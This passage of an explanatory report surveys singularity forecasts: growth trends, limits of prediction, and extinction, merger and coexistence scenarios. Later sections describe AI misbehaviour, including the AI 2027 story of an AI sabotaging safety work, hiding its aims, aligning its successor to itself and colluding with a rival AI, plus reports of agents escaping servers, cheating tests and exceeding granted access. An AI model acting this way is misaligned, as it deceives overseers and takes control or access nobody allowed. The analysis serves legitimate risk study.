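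In a reply below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. He wrote that the apparent speed-up after the year 1 disappears if the estimate of that year's population is wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the true error could easily be larger. But he did not think this helped the rival theory, that growth rose in separate jumps. Without the unreliable figures, the evidence comes mainly from the period since 1500, when growth clearly accelerated over several centuries. The rival theory also has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is false. Christiano suspected that people take it seriously mainly because they have always heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

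This is a fair defence of acceleration as a starting assumption, but it concedes a lot. Much of the long-run argument's appeal comes from the length of the record. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, for example, claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. If the ancient figures are little more than guesses, nobody can know what that economist would have found. The pattern then covers about five centuries, most of them during or leading up to the industrial revolution.

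Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Kremer's finding that growth rises in proportion to size corresponds to a *B* of 1, but any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. He added that a series of jumps need not be more reassuring than a smooth curve. If each new era is a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, the jumps come ever closer together and also end in a singularity. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

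### The evidence of slower growth

The figures for recent decades are much more reliable, and most of them count against the argument. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, a period that includes the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, and Roodman calls the steadiness of that growth remarkable. Growth in world output has held up better than population growth, partly because countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, which they can do only once.

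The economist Robert Gordon expects growth to stay slow. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870, including electric light, the combustion engine and running water, changed daily life in ways that could happen only once, and that computers have done less. His evidence is good for the period he studied, but it cannot rule out an invention of a different kind, just as the much longer record of slow growth in the farming era did not rule out the Industrial Revolution.

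In a study circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for early signs of a break in the growth trend. He reasoned that if computers were about to take over the economy, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated and most of his tests were negative, so he concluded that an economic singularity was not near. His data end before the spread of chatbots and AI agents and so provide little evidence about the effects of either, but anyone can repeat the tests with newer figures.

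Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report results that bear on the first of Nordhaus's tests. They study total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists usually assume that it grows by a steady percentage, but they find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it grows by a steady amount. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year but by only 1 percent in the year after it reaches 200. This is slower than exponential growth, let alone hyperbolic growth, though total factor productivity leaves out the contribution of a growing population.

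The additive pattern has also had breaks. In the earlier paper *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that the yearly gain became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If these dates are right, neither the computer nor the internet produced another such increase.

The long-run record is therefore good evidence that growth rates can jump, but a poor guide to whether another jump is due. Growth jumped around the industrial revolution and probably did so when people took up farming, so a lifetime of steady growth does not rule out a future break. But two jumps thousands of years apart are too little evidence to predict when another will come, and the smooth curves that seem to predict a date have either failed, like the one from 1960, or rest on guesses about the ancient world. Roodman does not fully trust his own model, which makes an explosion this century almost certain. In the discussion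 below Garfinkel's post, he wrote that growth may well speed up in episodes, and that he would put "significant weight" on all of them being in the past.

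## Whether anything can be predicted beyond the singularity, and how the predictions are sorted

A growth curve can at best give a date for the singularity. It contains nothing about what would happen to people afterwards, and some writers doubt that anyone can know. Their argument is short:

1. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as intelligent as that mind.
2. After the singularity, minds far more intelligent than people will shape events.
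3. So people today cannot predict events after the singularity.

This is the reasoning behind the "horizon" meaning of the word. If it holds, every forecast of extinction, merger or peaceful coexistence is worthless.

### The wall that novelists met

Vinge came to the idea through fiction. After writing a story about a chimpanzee with boosted intelligence, he tried to write one about something like an amplified human. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI and mathematics, opens with Vinge's account of this rejection.

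By 1993 Vinge thought that science fiction writers in general had the same problem. He wrote that authors of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their grandest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to beings that no author could portray. Comic-book writers had told him they worried about how to draw anything spectacular once everyday technology could produce every visible effect.

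Predicting what happens after a singularity is difficult, but it is easier than writing a novel with a superintelligent character. The novelist has to supply the character's inventions and conversation, whereas a forecaster may only need to predict the outcome.

The argument's first premise applies only to minds qualitatively better than human ones, which Vinge called "strongly superhuman". People could follow the reasoning of a merely faster mind if they had enough time.

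### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two men's chess apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them in any position. He still expects Kasparov to win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and thinks Kasparov can achieve it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but he knows the car will end up at the airport.

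The first premise is therefore true of a superior mind's exact actions but not of their results. Arbital explains that Deep Blue's programmers could no longer foresee its moves once they had made it play better than they could. They never doubted, however, that it would try to win. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, the premise is false even for individual moves.

A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post saw nothing remarkable in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. That is a fair point, but it also shows a weakness in the chess reply. The thermostat's owner chose the setting and so knows the goal, as do Kasparov's admirers and the airport passenger. Nobody may know the goal of a superintelligent machine, in which case the reply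 supports only a conditional forecast that the machine will probably achieve whatever goal it has.

Arbital argues that some predictions are still possible, because some means are useful for almost any end. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could tell that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Likewise, a superintelligence would probably want energy and materials whatever its final aim, and the best-known argument for extinction starts from this premise.

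Chess is also a small, closed world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock the board over. Nothing outside the game is at stake, and everybody knows that the possible results are a win, a draw and a loss. A machine that acts in the world at large has no such boundary around its actions, and someone who feels sure that it could never do a certain thing may have failed to think of the method.

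The chess reply therefore refutes the claim that people can know nothing about smarter minds. But people learn little from it about what such minds would do with humanity, because that depends on the minds' goals, and the chess example assumes the goal is already known.

### The discussion of 1998

Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited scientists and writers to comment on Vinge's claims. Vinge answered the comments, and an open debate followed on an email list. Most of the objections were to his claim that the world after human-level machines would be unknowable. Vinge had instead expected people to doubt that such machines were possible.

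Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, while humans can already use language, logic and several sciences of the mind to describe minds quite unlike their own. He agreed that superhuman minds would make the future harder to predict, but he did not think they would make prediction impossible. He also judged Vinge's claims about speed by what economists know about growth, as he would for any other technology.

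Bostrom thought economics would still apply after the singularity only if many independent agents competed, since some of their behaviour would then follow from economic rationality. But he suspected that there might be only one agent, in which case a theory of prices and wages would have little to describe.

Michael Nielsen, who works on quantum computing, used physics to identify limits on what a superintelligence could do. If relativity is correct, no machine, however intelligent, will send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. So people can discover some things a superintelligence could never do, sometimes without learning any new physics. But these limits leave open nearly everything that people want to know, including whether anyone will be alive in 2100.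 Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social and political institutions.

Hal Finney, a programmer, used the insect comparison to argue the opposite, that people might predict posthuman behaviour in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it treats them as large animals and flies away, which is usually right. Lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from human beings. The example is less comforting than Finney intended, because a butterfly cannot predict the plough or the insecticide. Its simple model works for dangers its ancestors met often but fails for new ones, and people would have no earlier experience of a singularity.

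Vinge moderated his position, and Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly persuaded him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson had little objection to the milder claim that progress would become harder to understand, and thought they now disagreed mainly about timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that after another billion years of progress, humanity's descendants might live in a world we can hardly picture now. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

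On this view, how far ahead people can predict depends on the speed of change, which in turn depends on research returns and bottlenecks. People could correct their forecasts during a transition that took fifty years, but if it took a month, they would have to rely on what they believed at the start. Vinge told his critics that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, although he found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

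### The view from outside and the view from inside

Hutter distinguishes two kinds of observer. His "outsiders" are ordinary biological people who take no part in the singularity, and his "insiders" are minds that run as software.

Outsiders would lose track of the insiders in stages. At first they could record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Later their recording equipment would no longer keep up, and they could measure only coarse quantities, much as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas without following its molecules. Insiders might slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can absorb only so much. Eventually the insiders' world might look like noise, because an efficient society would compress its data, and fully compressed data have no pattern left.

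Life might seem fairly normal to the insiders. Hutter supposes that the software society would at first resemble the human one, with individuals who cooperate and compete. Some things would be easier, such as copying objects. Others, such as building a faster computer inside the simulation, would be impossible if the society had a fixed amount of computing power. The society would still produce new inventions, fashions and art.

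In Hutter's view, the wall comes from the observer's limits, not from the future itself. He also predicts what will happen to the outsiders, which doesn't require understanding the insiders. If the singularity is directed inwards, so that a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, the outsiders can watch from a safe distance. If it is directed outwards and turns more and more matter into computers, the outsiders must compete with it for resources, and they will lose. They can flee for a time, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape and ends or "converts" their existence.

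This is the chess reply applied to people, and it has the same gap, because the forecast follows only once somebody knows which way the expansion will go. Hutter says the direction depends on outside constraints, and that computing currently grows in both directions, with more machines as well as faster ones.

### What someone who knows nothing may claim

Anyone who holds that nothing can be known beyond the singularity cannot promise immortality or predict extinction. They also cannot recommend caution, because they cannot know whether it would help. Bostrom made this last objection in 1998, when he wrote that complete scepticism would leave people without a reason to try to steer the event. He and Hanson both complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept intelligent people from thinking further.

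Yudkowsky, then eighteen or nineteen, mixed the two attitudes in his own contribution to that discussion. He replied "Mu", a Zen term that rejects a question as wrongly put, to the question of what life would be like after the singularity, and admitted that he could not model the event. He replied "Yes" to the question of whether it would be a good thing, arguing that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good. He now expects such minds to kill everybody. Both forecasts depend on a belief about the machines' goals, and a strict unpredictability argument would rule out both.

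Vinge's essay has the same trouble to a lesser degree. He can consistently call extinction "one possibility", since someone who knows nothing about the future can still list what might happen. But he also predicts what will happen after the singularity, starting with the end of the human era. He writes that the world will then involve networks of extremely high bandwidth, and that strongly superhuman beings will probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. He expects them to copy and merge pieces of the self, and a self to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He denies that an ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also sketches an ethics for the new era, with rules that distinguish one self from another by the bandwidth of the connection between them, and thinks that knowledge and memory "need never be lost".

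These passages make sense if Vinge held the weaker view, that the future will be harder to understand than any before it. They also suggest that general predictions can still be made. Nearly all of the passages start from a general feature of software, such as the ease of copying it, and none gives details of what anybody would do.

### Three families of outcomes

Writers have sorted the possible outcomes in several ways. Eden divides them by who becomes superintelligent. In his first scenario machines do, and the singularity is potentially one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the second, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and their descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger. He blames much of the confusion in public debate on the use of one word for both scenarios. The division is useful, but it ties each scenario too closely to one outcome.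 Superintelligent machines might leave people alive and well, and Vinge feared what enhanced humans might do to everyone else.

Chalmers gave four options for the place of people in a world that already contains superintelligent machines. Under extinction, there are no people. Under isolation, people live on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because the machines stay in a virtual world. Under inferiority, people share a world with the machines as lesser beings. Under integration, people become superintelligent themselves, through enhancement or uploading. Chalmers preferred integration because he thought isolation would cut people off from progress and inferiority might make their lives much less significant.

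The physicist Max Tegmark drew up a longer list in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The table sorts his twelve scenarios by who survives and who holds power. The last column assigns each to one of three families: extinction, merger or succession, and coexistence.

| Scenario | What happens | Do humans survive? | Who holds power? | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquerors | Machines get rid of people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | No | Machines | Extinction |
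| Descendants | Machines replace people, who accept them as worthy heirs | No | Machines | Merger or succession |
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads and machines live under property rights | Yes | Mostly machines | Coexistence, with merger for some |
| Benevolent dictator | A machine openly runs society, and most people approve | Yes | One machine | Coexistence |
| Protector god | A hidden machine looks after people, who feel in control | Yes | One machine, mostly unseen | Coexistence |
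| Gatekeeper | A machine only prevents anyone from building another superintelligence | Yes | People, apart from that ban | Coexistence |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces | Yes | Whoever controls the machine | Coexistence |
| Zookeeper | A machine keeps some people, who are miserable | Some | One machine | Coexistence |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads share wealth without private property | Yes | People, cyborgs and uploads | None: no superintelligence |
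| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research | Yes | A human government | None: no superintelligence |
| Reversion | People return to a life without advanced technology | Yes | People | None: no superintelligence |
| Self-destruction | People wipe themselves out first, for example by nuclear war | No | Nobody | None: no superintelligence |

A third of Tegmark's scenarios have no superintelligence, so they describe ways of never reaching a singularity. Self-destruction is one of them, although it ends in extinction. Chalmers did not need such cases because he assumed that the machines already existed.

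Chalmers's extinction and integration belong to separate families, while his isolation and inferiority are both forms of coexistence. His list has no obvious place for the enslaved god scenario, in which ordinary people keep a superintelligence under control. None of Tegmark's scenarios has all of humanity merging with machines, the outcome Kurzweil predicts.

The hardest case to place is "Descendants", in which humans are biologically extinct. Whether anything was lost depends on whether the machines count as humanity's heirs, which is also disputed in the case of uploading. This report puts the scenario under succession because the people in it regard the machines as their children, but someone who thinks those people are mistaken would move it up one row.

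Coexistence is by far the broadest family of predicted outcomes. It includes futures in which people command a superintelligence and futures in which they are kept in a zoo, so a forecast that humans will survive alongside the machines leaves open most of what people would care about. Humans lose control in many of these outcomes, but not all.

### Why ignorance does not make the outcomes equally likely

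If someone who knows little about a set of possible outcomes gives each the same probability, like the faces of a die, the result depends on how the list was drawn up. Extinction gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is survival, a third if there are three families of outcomes, and a quarter with Chalmers's four options. On Tegmark's list, the one scenario in which machines exterminate people gets a twelfth. The person knows equally little each time, so none of these figures can measure the danger.

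Chess provides a second reason. Arbital describes someone who has no idea what Deep Blue will play next and so gives each of its 20 legal moves a probability of 5 percent, which is reasonable for a person who knows no better. Suppose another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same odds. The person has the same expectations about each program's next move, but can still be nearly certain that Deep Blue will win and RandomBlue will play very badly.

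Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* explains that he becomes more confident he will lose when a stronger player makes a move he did not expect. If his opponent is playing at random, he can instead expect an easier win after a surprising move. The conclusion someone should draw from not understanding a superintelligence therefore depends on what they believe about its competence and goals.

Uncertainty usually leaves room for such beliefs. In 1998, Nielsen gave the example of the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain of the result beforehand, but Bill Clinton was plainly more likely to win than Bob Dole. That forecast drew on polls and many earlier elections, while a forecast about superintelligence has no earlier cases to draw on and relies on arguments about what goals the machines would have.

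The lists may also be incomplete. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested that a vastly superior machine would consider possibilities that people cannot conceive of. Anyone who divides all their confidence among Tegmark's twelve scenarios assigns zero probability to such possibilities.

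## Predictions that humanity dies out

Writers who predict extinction think people would die under almost any goal a superintelligent machine might have, unless that goal specifically included keeping them alive and well. They therefore think it hardly matters that nobody knows what the machine's goals would be.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early version of this view, listing a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. In its example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked in the process. This happens because its programmers mistakenly gave one task priority over everything else, not because the machine is hostile to people.

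Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. That figure covers every cause he listed, including nuclear war and asteroids. It also covers disasters that people survive but that permanently ruin their prospects. He listed a superintelligence with faulty goals as a possible cause of these as well as of extinction, so he did not think such a machine would necessarily kill everyone.

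### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turned the warning into a prediction. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Machines will exceed people in every ability that matters for gaining and keeping power.
2. The machines' goals will not reliably match what people want.
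3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal.
4. People could not stop machines so much more capable than themselves.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found 14 chains of this type from 12 speakers.

The four premises alone imply only that humans lose control. For humans to die out, the machines' plans must also be incompatible with human survival. The speakers in the study claim that this is true of most possible goals.

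The first premise doesn't require runaway self-improvement, although slower progress would give people longer to find and correct their mistakes.

### Why a clever machine need not be kind

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant might reject the second premise, because they expect a more rational being to understand morality better and to act on it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument for extinction has to assume otherwise. Bostrom named this assumption the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently.

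Yudkowsky and Soares defend the thesis in *Orthogonality*, a page of the book's online supplement. They imagine someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family and who would not stop after realising that the cubes were boring. A machine could have the same skills and simply take whichever actions produced the most cubes. It might do brilliantly in a written exam on ethics, because it could work out what people consider good, but its answers would not influence its actions. The machine wouldn't need feelings either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that only a conscious machine could be a threat as a common misconception.

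The example shows only that a superintelligent cube-maker is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly move from this modest claim to a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice and a friendly machine is therefore extremely unlikely. That criticism is fair against anyone who relies on the thesis alone, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't. They concede that the thesis doesn't show how hard it is to give a machine a particular goal, and they base the second premise on how companies make AI. Engineers adjust a huge network until it scores well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce complicated, strange preferences that nobody intended.

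### Why different goals lead to similar actions

Philosophers call the third premise instrumental convergence. According to Arbital, machines with quite different goals would all seek energy and materials. None could do its work after a shutdown, so each would have a reason to prevent one, even if it had nothing like a fear of death.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends as credible the argument that pursuing these shared means would lead an AI to attempt a takeover, but says extensive empirical evidence would be needed to establish it. The premise is strongest for open-ended goals, such as making as many cubes as possible, because more resources always help. A machine with the goal of making only a hundred cubes would have much less use for extra resources.

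On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people tend to die as a side effect when a machine that does not care about them uses the world's resources for its own ends. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that such a machine would not leave Earth alone just because the sun provides far more energy than anything on the planet. It could use both, and would take the energy stored in living things as long as collecting it used less energy than it yielded. Using up the sun would kill everybody anyway. The machine might also have a defensive motive, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another to rival it.

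In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the machine would most likely consume the Earth for resources. They add that their book's title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

### Why there might be no warning

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. Unlike a chess program, which starts with the same pieces as its opponent, a new machine would own no factories and would depend on people for its electricity. This early weakness is one reason to expect a sudden end. If the machine revealed its aims while people could still switch it off, it would probably lose, whereas if it behaved well, people would give it more trust, access and equipment. It would therefore have no reason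 to reveal a conflict before it could win.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Will there be warning shots?* that less capable machines might reveal the danger earlier. They list cases in which models have already cheated on coding problems or tried to escape from servers in laboratory tests. But they doubt that such warnings will help, because a machine a tenth of the way to superintelligence would do much less than a tenth of the damage. The early incidents therefore look minor, and people get used to them.

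People could also draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Covid pandemic as a precedent. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted.

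This part of the argument is hard to test. Misbehaviour would be a sign of danger, but a machine waiting for its chance would behave perfectly. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. The charge in that title is fair insofar as good behaviour can't disprove the prediction. But a prediction that is hard to test may still be true, and researchers could learn more by examining how the machines work inside.

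### The worse ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo with Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes in detail how such an end could come about. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about fifty times as fast. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks and honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, it rewarded the appearance of honesty as much as honesty itself. Agent-4 therefore treats the company's rules as a nuisance to put up with when necessary.

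OpenBrain's researchers find that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its internal activity, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that monitor this activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

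Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests rather than the company's. By December, Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals instead.

Life then improves enormously, and by 2029 most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. The American and Chinese systems have different goals, but they secretly agree to support each other against humans. They design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and present it to the public as part of a peace treaty. In mid-2030, people are in the way of its expanding factories, so Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with biological weapons that do no harm until it triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

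In this scenario the killing is sudden, but people lose control over a period of months, two and a half years earlier. Someone who values self-government most would say that human life as it is known had ended by early 2028, although most people were then pleased with how things were going. The extinction itself is open to some dispute, because robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival, and anyone who accepts uploading as survival would count a revived copy as a survivor.

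Kokotajlo and colleagues present the story as one of many possible futures. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also wrote a more hopeful ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and humans remain in control.

A story with this many steps is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and Bostrom warned in 2002 that people may overestimate the likelihood of disasters that make good stories. But most of the details could change without saving anyone, because the outcome depends on Agent-4 acquiring the wrong goals, people failing to act on the warning, and no machine of similar power being on their side.

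### Whether training can get the goals right

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training may not shape AI systems' goals well enough, even though these systems already do most of what people ask. A machine could behave well 95 percent of the time for many reasons, they write, and most of those reasons would not lead to a good future once it could reshape the world. Similarly, an employee who fears the boss and one who shares the boss's aims may behave alike until the boss leaves.

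They contrast AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and most of the later missions succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could, in principle, build a machine that wanted to do what they meant, without listing every human value. They are pessimistic about current methods and the hurry to build superintelligence. However, a review in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, counts how hard it is to get a machine's goals right among the questions their book leaves open. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons not to treat present behaviour as proof of good goals, but these reasons do not show that bad goals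 are nearly certain.

### Rival machines and defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the worse ending of *AI 2027* gives superhuman tools to only one side. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a world advanced enough to produce biological weapons like those in the scenario would also give humanity powers far beyond today's, so an attack might well fail to kill everyone. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own computers and acts in their interests.

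Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that, in the worse ending, nobody ever learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so the defenders' AIs would be no more trustworthy than the attackers'. Eli Lifland, another member of the AI 2027 team, thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could work out how to judge an AI's goals.

Kokotajlo's reply is strong if all the leading machines go wrong in similar ways, which is plausible if companies train them with similar methods. If they go wrong in different ways, rivalry between them might offer some protection. The secret deal between the American and Chinese systems has to last for years, even though either might gain by exposing the other. One honest machine of similar ability could also reveal the plot, if people believed it.

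### Defeat without extinction

Killing everyone is harder than defeating them, because some people will always be in remote places, bunkers or submarines. Their isolation would matter a great deal if a machine had to attack while people could still fight back. It would offer little protection against a machine that already controlled the factories and weapons, since that machine could hunt survivors indefinitely. A more hopeful possibility is that a machine that people could not threaten would not bother to kill them.

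The machine might also care about people a little. If it commanded the resources of the solar system, it would need only a tiny fraction of them to keep eight billion people comfortable, so even faint concern might be enough for it to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine's concern for people would have to be exactly the right kind. People who want to preserve nature might still eliminate parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and a machine that wanted to preserve people might alter them to suit its other preferences. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might value all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or it might put digital copies of people into a simulation and leave them there, at the mercy of whoever first learned to control it.

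These examples are illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a machine to acquire such a concern at all. But people, or copies of them, survive in several of the examples, so the reply is a good argument against expecting a pleasant future and a much weaker argument for extinction. Anyone who thinks a machine might acquire some slight concern for people should give more weight to survival under its control.

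### The evidence of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents acted beyond the authority people had given them, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that those models were still pursuing a test score, the incident supports the third premise, because a harmless goal led them to take access that nobody had granted. It is also a mild version of Bostrom's example, in which one task outranks everything else. The incident is much weaker evidence that a machine would aim to kill anyone, or that it could hide a lasting goal for years as Agent-5 does, since people found out what OpenAI's models had done.

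In September, AI researchers said publicly that AI might kill all of humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." Researchers at AI companies know current systems well, but that knowledge is of limited help in predicting future ones.

Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking machines posed a large existential risk or that they posed none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still quoted her conclusion in October 2026. The year's incidents make it harder to argue that there is no risk, but they do little to justify near-certainty of extinction, which depends on machines far more capable than those involved.

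### Weapons that people make with AI

People might also use AI to kill everyone deliberately. This could happen before any singularity, because the AI would not need to have its own goals or be superintelligent.

Biological weapons cause the most concern. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that general-purpose chatbots can give more people the knowledge to cause harm, and that specialised biological design tools may increase what experts can do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI agents help design a new pathogen that spreads before health authorities recognise it.

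The fear of human extinction is older than modern AI. Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of self-copying nanomachines as the most probable cause of sudden extinction, above a badly programmed superintelligence. He also warned of engineered viruses. Australian researchers trying to develop a mouse contraceptive had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

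Human attackers would find it much harder to kill everyone than a superintelligence would. A terrorist group would have no army of drones to hunt down survivors, and few people would want a weapon that was sure to kill them too. So it is much easier to imagine a terrible pandemic than extinction.

Solving the problem of machines' goals would not remove this danger and could make it worse, because a machine that reliably did what its owner wanted would also help an owner who wanted a weapon. But defenders could use such machines too, to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, so Buterin's objection is stronger here than against a rogue superintelligence. They would still have to act quickly enough, and Bostrom saw no guarantee that defence would always keep up with attack.

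## Predictions that humans merge with machines or are succeeded by them

Some forecasters expect human beings in their present form to disappear without anyone killing them. In these accounts something continues, such as a person's memories in a new body or a civilisation of machines that people built, but whether it is human is debatable. In a merger, the people alive at the start are themselves changed, whereas in a succession they die as people always have and machines replace them as the next generation.

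### Kurzweil's steps to merger

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expects three overlapping technologies to produce the merger. Genetic medicine would slow and then reverse ageing. Nanotechnology would produce robots small enough to travel in the blood, where they would fight infections, do the work of organs and eventually link the brain to computers. The third and most important technology is human-level AI. Kurzweil forecasts that machines will have more computing capacity than all living human brains together by the early 2030s, and that in 2045 a thousand dollars will buy a billion times the capacity of every human brain of 2005.

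In Kurzweil's account, people add to their brains gradually, so the artificial part of their thinking grows while the biological part stays the same. If the two parts were equal in some year and the artificial part then doubled annually, the biological brain would do about a thousandth of the thinking ten years later. This doesn't trouble Kurzweil, because he regards a person as an evolving pattern rather than a particular collection of molecules. He also expects people to change their bodies at will. Hutter, who describes the same process less warmly, argues that only the artificial part of an enhanced person can grow explosively, so the biological brain ends up superfluous.

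In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his main dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger, but some of the intermediate steps are behind schedule. He had expected tiny robots to scan living brains from the inside during the 2020s, and nobody has yet built one that can. The neuroscientist David Linden thinks the spaces inside the brain are too small for such robots to move through. He also argues that Kurzweil confuses biological data, which may grow exponentially, with biological insight, which he thinks grows only linearly. If Linden is right, better scanners alone will not make the merger possible by 2045.

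### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky adopted the phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) and answered the title's question: "Yes, but they will be our children."

Minsky expects surgeons, who already replace some failing organs, to learn to replace the rest, since a heart is only a clever pump. A brain transplant would not work, because the patient would lose the knowledge that makes them who they are. Instead, people would attach new parts to the brain, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins its two halves, and eventually replace all of it. Minsky thinks engineers could do this without copying every detail. Each part of a living system has evolved to be unaffected by most of what happens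 inside the smaller parts it depends on, so a replacement needs only to have the same important effects on the parts around it.

Minsky also thought that a person's memories would take up little space. In the experiments he cited, nobody learned and retained more than about two bits per second for long. Twelve hours a day at that rate for a hundred years comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. He saw no reason why skills such as painting or skiing should need much more, but he admitted that nobody had good estimates.

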